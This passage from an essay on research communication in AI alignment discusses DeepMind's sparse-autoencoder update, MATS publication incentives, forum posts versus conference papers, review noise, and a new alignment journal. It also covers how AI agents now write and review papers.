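The authors also claimed only that current SAEs had been outperformed on one important task, and said explicitly that they didn't consider SAEs useless. But the headline combined the probing results with the decision to change direction, and Nanda admitted that it was awkward to convey both at once. Someone who announces a decision along with a result should say how much of the decision the result explains.

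Other groups could repeat most of the experiment because the post named the model, the layer, the jailbreaks and most of the datasets. They couldn't repeat it exactly, since some of the unfamiliar prompts came from an internal DeepMind dataset. This is a weakness, though a different set of unfamiliar prompts would arguably be a better check.

Readers also learned from the decision how much weight the team gave its evidence, which the AUROC figures could not show. After spending most of a year on SAEs, the team had found the combined evidence strong enough to move its own people to other work. Other researchers could still disagree with that judgment, as Marks did.

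The rest of the post was rougher, with placeholders for missing cross-references and a new training penalty that the authors had barely evaluated. When a commenter objected that the penalty looked arbitrary, the authors agreed that it might be flawed. They said they would have checked it further if they were continuing with SAEs, but thought it was better to release it than not. That seems reasonable for an idea that others can easily test, provided nobody mistakes it for the main result.

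### How to label early work

DeepMind asked readers to treat its first update like an idea from a colleague at a lab meeting. Anthropic makes almost the same request at the top of its June 2026 updates and adds that some items are minor points it will probably never turn into a paper. OpenAI describes its alignment research blog as "Informal updates from the OpenAI team".

These labels set the right tone, but readers can't tell from them which claims to trust. OpenAI's label covers both a method for finding useful safety data and a personal essay on increasingly capable AI. Conjecture's report had plenty of warnings, but readers still remembered the 100,000 features. A label works better when it is placed beside the claim and is specific about the weakness, such as "We tested this on one model, and we suspect the autoencoders needed more training." If a number would mislead readers when quoted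 without its warning, the author should probably leave it out.

### Two posts on automated research

Researchers now face the same choices when they build tools that use AI agents to do alignment research. The post *fab: how to do alignment research at scale*, online by August 2026, describes a month of work on an interface to help one person make sense of work by many agents running in parallel. It reports that the tool is unfinished and that work is stuck on the central design problem, but presents the problem and the approach as still worth explaining. The post shows where one attempt stalled, which isn't enough to conclude that such a tool cannot work.

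Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives other researchers more to build on. It presents three case studies of failures from the logs of its alignment team's own automated research runs, and describes the scaffold (the software that organises the agents' work) and how the team analysed the logs. Three cases can't show how often these failures happen, but anyone running a similar system can look for them in their own logs.

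## Papers or posts: the pull of MATS and the case for the forum first

DeepMind's team could post a disappointing result with little risk because its members already had jobs and reputations. People entering the field often have neither, so the credential that Nanda recommends matters more to them. MATS has surveyed its participants about this for years.

### What MATS participants need

After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported what mentors thought 56 participants could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. Mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team. These were guesses about the mentors' own students, so they are better evidence of what MATS counted as success than of how many papers followed.

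At the end of the previous programme, in summer 2023, 75% of participants told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment. It was the most common obstacle at the end of the winter programme too, ahead of funding, though fewer people named it than at the start. MATS took the decline as a sign that people had stuck to a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction. It then accepted 36 of 50 applicants for an extension of several months, during which it expected them to turn their projects into publications.

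Participants could get funding for the extension without a finished conference paper. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, funded 30 of the 42 who applied, when most of their projects were only weeks old. The pressure to publish probably comes more from the jobs people want afterwards than from the need to fund the extension.

MATS now places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each round. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker that records each person's papers and citations, with 584 entries for the fifth to ninth cohorts. MATS warns that publication is a narrow outcome that misses some kinds of impact. But papers are easy to count, and if MATS ever selected applicants by the features that predict publication, it would tend to admit people who write papers.

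In a MATS survey of 106 alumni, respondents credited the programme with professional connections and a stronger résumé more often than with new skills. Satisfied alumni are more likely to answer a survey like this, so the results probably overstate the programme's benefits overall. It's less clear why that bias would lead alumni to cite a stronger résumé more often than new skills.

### The dispute over legible projects

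In 2025 a co-director of MATS argued on LessWrong with a critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs the site. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The co-director said participants' technical ability had risen steadily, judging by mentors' ratings, job placements and a programming test. The critic suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. AI companies pay very well for that skill, so a programme that wants to place people in jobs has a strong incentive to supply it.

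The co-director agreed with most of this, and said that more and more mentors cared mainly about how well someone carries out research rather than what they know about AI safety strategy. The co-director called this "a feature, not a bug", and said most of the technical mentors the critic admired seemed to think people could learn strategy on the job. The critic accepted that people often can, but was pessimistic about recruiting anyone who didn't care deeply about existential risk.

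A MATS mentor added that most projects at the latest poster session had looked shallow, though the mentor had only skimmed them and accepted that deep work is hard to finish in three months. The mentor blamed incentives. Even if mentors want participants to spend their time thinking, a project that outsiders can quickly recognise as research does more for a career. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking, which produced a few blog posts, and was now picking participants who seemed happy to do the same.

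Many participants will probably aim for a conference paper without anyone telling them to, because mentors choose people for their research skills, the programme is short, and participants worry about their publication records. Nobody in the exchange said that mentors steer people towards machine-learning conferences. A forum post can also show that its author runs experiments well, and Nanda's own participants have posted a sprint report.

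This matters most for negative results. Suppose a participant's method fails in week six of ten. They could write up the failure for the forum in a few days, or drop it and spend the last four weeks on something a conference might accept. Dropping it may be better for their record, but then nobody else learns that the method failed.

### The case for posting first

In 2023 a machine-learning academic argued on LessWrong that alignment researchers outside universities should write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. Many people agreed, but some of the replies made a good case for posting on the forum.

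Someone who had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong thought that waiting for peer review slowed the exchange of ideas enormously. Experts discuss journal articles in private, but they discuss a post in its comments, so everyone else can read the criticism too. For example, the reader who questioned Conjecture's sparsity penalty did so in public, and anyone building on the interim report could have followed up the criticism.

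The most detailed defence came from a researcher who applies neuroscience to alignment and had written no peer-reviewed papers about it in two years of full-time work. This researcher thought that, for some projects, getting the results into a machine-learning conference would halve the useful work done, and that the loss would be greater if it changed the choice of question. Academics already often chase fashionable topics or split one result into several papers to improve their records.

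The same researcher denied that posts reach fewer experts, and was confident that far more neuroscientists knew the ideas than if the same time had gone into journal papers. People who had published peer-reviewed papers had sometimes remarked that this researcher might be the first person, apart from close collaborators and referees, to read their work in detail.

The researcher also compared alignment to climate modelling. Climate modellers should spend most of their time working with each other, in their own jargon, and somebody will still explain the results to everyone else. Likewise, safety researchers in computer science departments talk to the wider field constantly, so good ideas from the forums should reach it through them.

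Forum authors also don't have to please reviewers. Even a strong supporter of academic publishing, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning, complained that authors often write papers to impress a reviewer instead of being open about what the work achieved. Nanda's advice to leave the packaging until last limits this problem, but forum authors can mostly avoid it.

### The case for writing a paper

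The academic who started the discussion was mainly worried about people alignment researchers had never met. A stranger might have the expertise a project lacks, and more machine-learning researchers were becoming interested in safety. Yet some alignment researchers had told the academic that they didn't need papers because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

The academic also made the admittedly cynical suggestion that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to them. Others found this implausible, since anyone can follow a link to a forum post. A simpler explanation is that people avoid writing papers because it is slow and boring.

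A researcher who writes regularly for both journals and forums made what seems the best argument for papers. The researcher wrote that it is easy to believe you are making progress when a reviewer would quickly notice that someone had already done the work or that you hadn't thought it through. Writing for review forced the researcher to think more clearly. It also gave people outside the community something to build on. Most of that benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only the burden on themselves will publish too little.

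The researcher also worried about people who had never written a peer-reviewed paper. They can't weigh the downsides properly, and if they never learn to write one, they can't move to academic venues later.

Outsiders' reactions support the worry about clarity. One commenter had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed the author was unknown for a reason. Others couldn't connect the argument to code or mathematics well enough to judge it, and one said "I can't even say it is wrong". Such reactions are a particular problem for a negative result, which readers may already blame on the author.

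Authors who only post may also lose credit. Another commenter warned that academics could take an idea from LessWrong and publish it as their own, and that even if nobody did, the original author would get fewer citations and less recognition. But Cunningham and colleagues did credit Conjecture's interim report, and a dated post at least shows who had the idea first, though a preprint is safer.

The neuroscience-minded researcher's experience probably doesn't generalise to beginners. The journal-and-forum author replied that this researcher had a PhD and was unusually active in seeking out readers, while many people in the field have neither advantage. But the benefits of papers mostly come from writing clearly, checking earlier work and producing something citable, and a preprint is enough for all three. The journal-and-forum author endorsed starting with arXiv papers, and noted that their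 main drawback is less feedback. So the remaining question is how much conference review adds.

### How much a conference decision is worth

In 2021 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of those papers. The organisers estimated that if they had run the process again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. A smaller experiment at the 2014 conference had given a similar result.

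Two committees that disagree on 23% of submissions can differ on half of the papers they accept. Suppose each accepts 230 papers out of 1,000, and they disagree on 230. Then 115 papers get in only with the first committee, 115 only with the second, and 115 with both. Two committees choosing at random would agree on about 53 acceptances, so the reviewers did better than chance, but many papers got in or missed out because of who happened to read them.

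An author who waits five months for a decision therefore gets a rather noisy one, and a rejection is only weak evidence that the result is wrong. An acceptance still helps on a job application, and the reviewers' comments may improve the paper even if they reject it.

Part of the problem is how conferences match reviewers to papers. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced in October that it would take submissions all year instead of at one annual deadline. It explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, assignments depend on who is available and not necessarily on who knows the topic. An alignment paper at a general conference could easily go to reviewers who have never read earlier work on its question.

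### A journal that pays its reviewers

Forum readers may know the topic better, but they don't have to read any given post. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, argued in 2026 that forum feedback is extremely uneven, and that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They also thought workshops filter papers poorly and are expensive to attend.

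They were promoting a journal and gave no measurements. Still, their point about forums fits the low average number of comments on Alignment Forum posts. Their point about workshops is harder to check, and it matters less to someone who mainly wants feedback on unfinished work.

The journal's main remedy is to pay reviewers. Under one schedule the founders proposed, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders had already tried paying reviewers for the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, at a planned cost of about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies, so payment may need to depend on the whole exchange.

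The other remedy is a public summary of each accepted paper, written by a reviewer, which the founders first called a reviewer abstract. It covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and suggests who should read it. For one ODYSSEY paper on decision theory, the reviewer warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. A reader learns much more from this than from the word "accepted". A good forum comment can do the same job, but the journal makes sure that every accepted paper gets a summary. Rejected papers don't get one, so readers won't learn from the journal why a paper failed.

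The Alignment Journal's founders hope to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, though they didn't expect to manage it at first. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. That month, its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Only three of their nine reviewer places were filled. Even when reviewers are paid, finding suitable experts may be the slow part.

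The Alignment Journal also won't suit most of the results that people in this field post early. Its editors want more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples and refutations of published work, but they reject interpretability findings without review if the paper makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would almost certainly reject Mira's comparison of two probes for this reason, and probably DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders too.

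A theorist with a failed proof strategy has a better chance. The journal normally requires submissions to be on a public preprint server already, so the author can share the result without waiting for the review. But the journal is archival, so the author has to choose between it and a conference.

### When an AI agent can write the paper

Each of these signals depends partly on how much work a paper takes, and the work required has fallen sharply. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) wrote in June that coding agents can easily produce workshop-quality papers with minimal human help. He gave an agent a few papers to start from and a generic outline of how research works, and after a few hours on a GPU machine it could produce a plausible submission. Reputable conferences have accepted papers written with more elaborate systems.

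Raffel put submissions to NeurIPS 2026 at around 40,000, up from around 20,000 the year before. He thought AI was probably speeding up many parts of research, so not all of the increase comes from papers that agents wrote alone. At three reviews each, 40,000 papers would need 120,000 reviews. If the organisers can't find enough good reviewers, decisions will probably become even noisier than they were in 2021.

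Workshop acceptance probably loses the most value as a credential. It used to show that a newcomer could finish a small project and write a readable paper about it, which an AI agent can now do in an afternoon. The paper may still be correct and useful, but a mentor can no longer infer much from it about the person who submitted it. Preprints have the same problem, and arXiv's monthly cap doesn't solve it.

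Forum posts are even easier to generate, and a polished post was never strong evidence of competence. But forum readers can question an author in public and see whether the answers make sense. This is only a partial check, because the author could also use AI to write the replies. Running the code or repeating the main experiment is a better check, and AI tools make that easier too.

The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely. It expects to give editors the output of AI-text detectors as a reason to look more closely, because easily recognisable AI-written text still tends to accompany poor work. Editors won't reject a paper because of a detector's output alone.

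AI can also do some of the reviewing. For its 2026 conference, AAAI, a large AI society, gave each of 22,977 submissions one labelled AI review with no score or recommendation. The Alignment Journal describes the results in its overview of AI reviewing tools. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. But 49.4% of the reviewers who responded said the AI had missed things a human would catch, and it tended to judge novelty and significance badly. These results are opinions and don't show how many of the reported errors were real.

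The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and took under 24 hours, so someone with an interim result can get a useful technical check before posting it, without submitting to a conference. They still need human readers to judge whether the result matters, and a busy conference may not have very good ones.

Raffel made three suggestions, some of which he called fairly ridiculous. One was a journal that accepts only handwritten papers, so that authors have to put in at least some effort. Another was a fully automatic journal that charges a small fee and decides within minutes. Acceptance would show that a paper meets the most basic requirements.

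His most practical idea was a conference without submissions. Its committee would invite people whose work from the past year or so had proved important. Producing more papers wouldn't be a quick way in, because the committee would judge work by what other researchers had done with it. This would suit early results that others had built on, if the committee counted forum posts.
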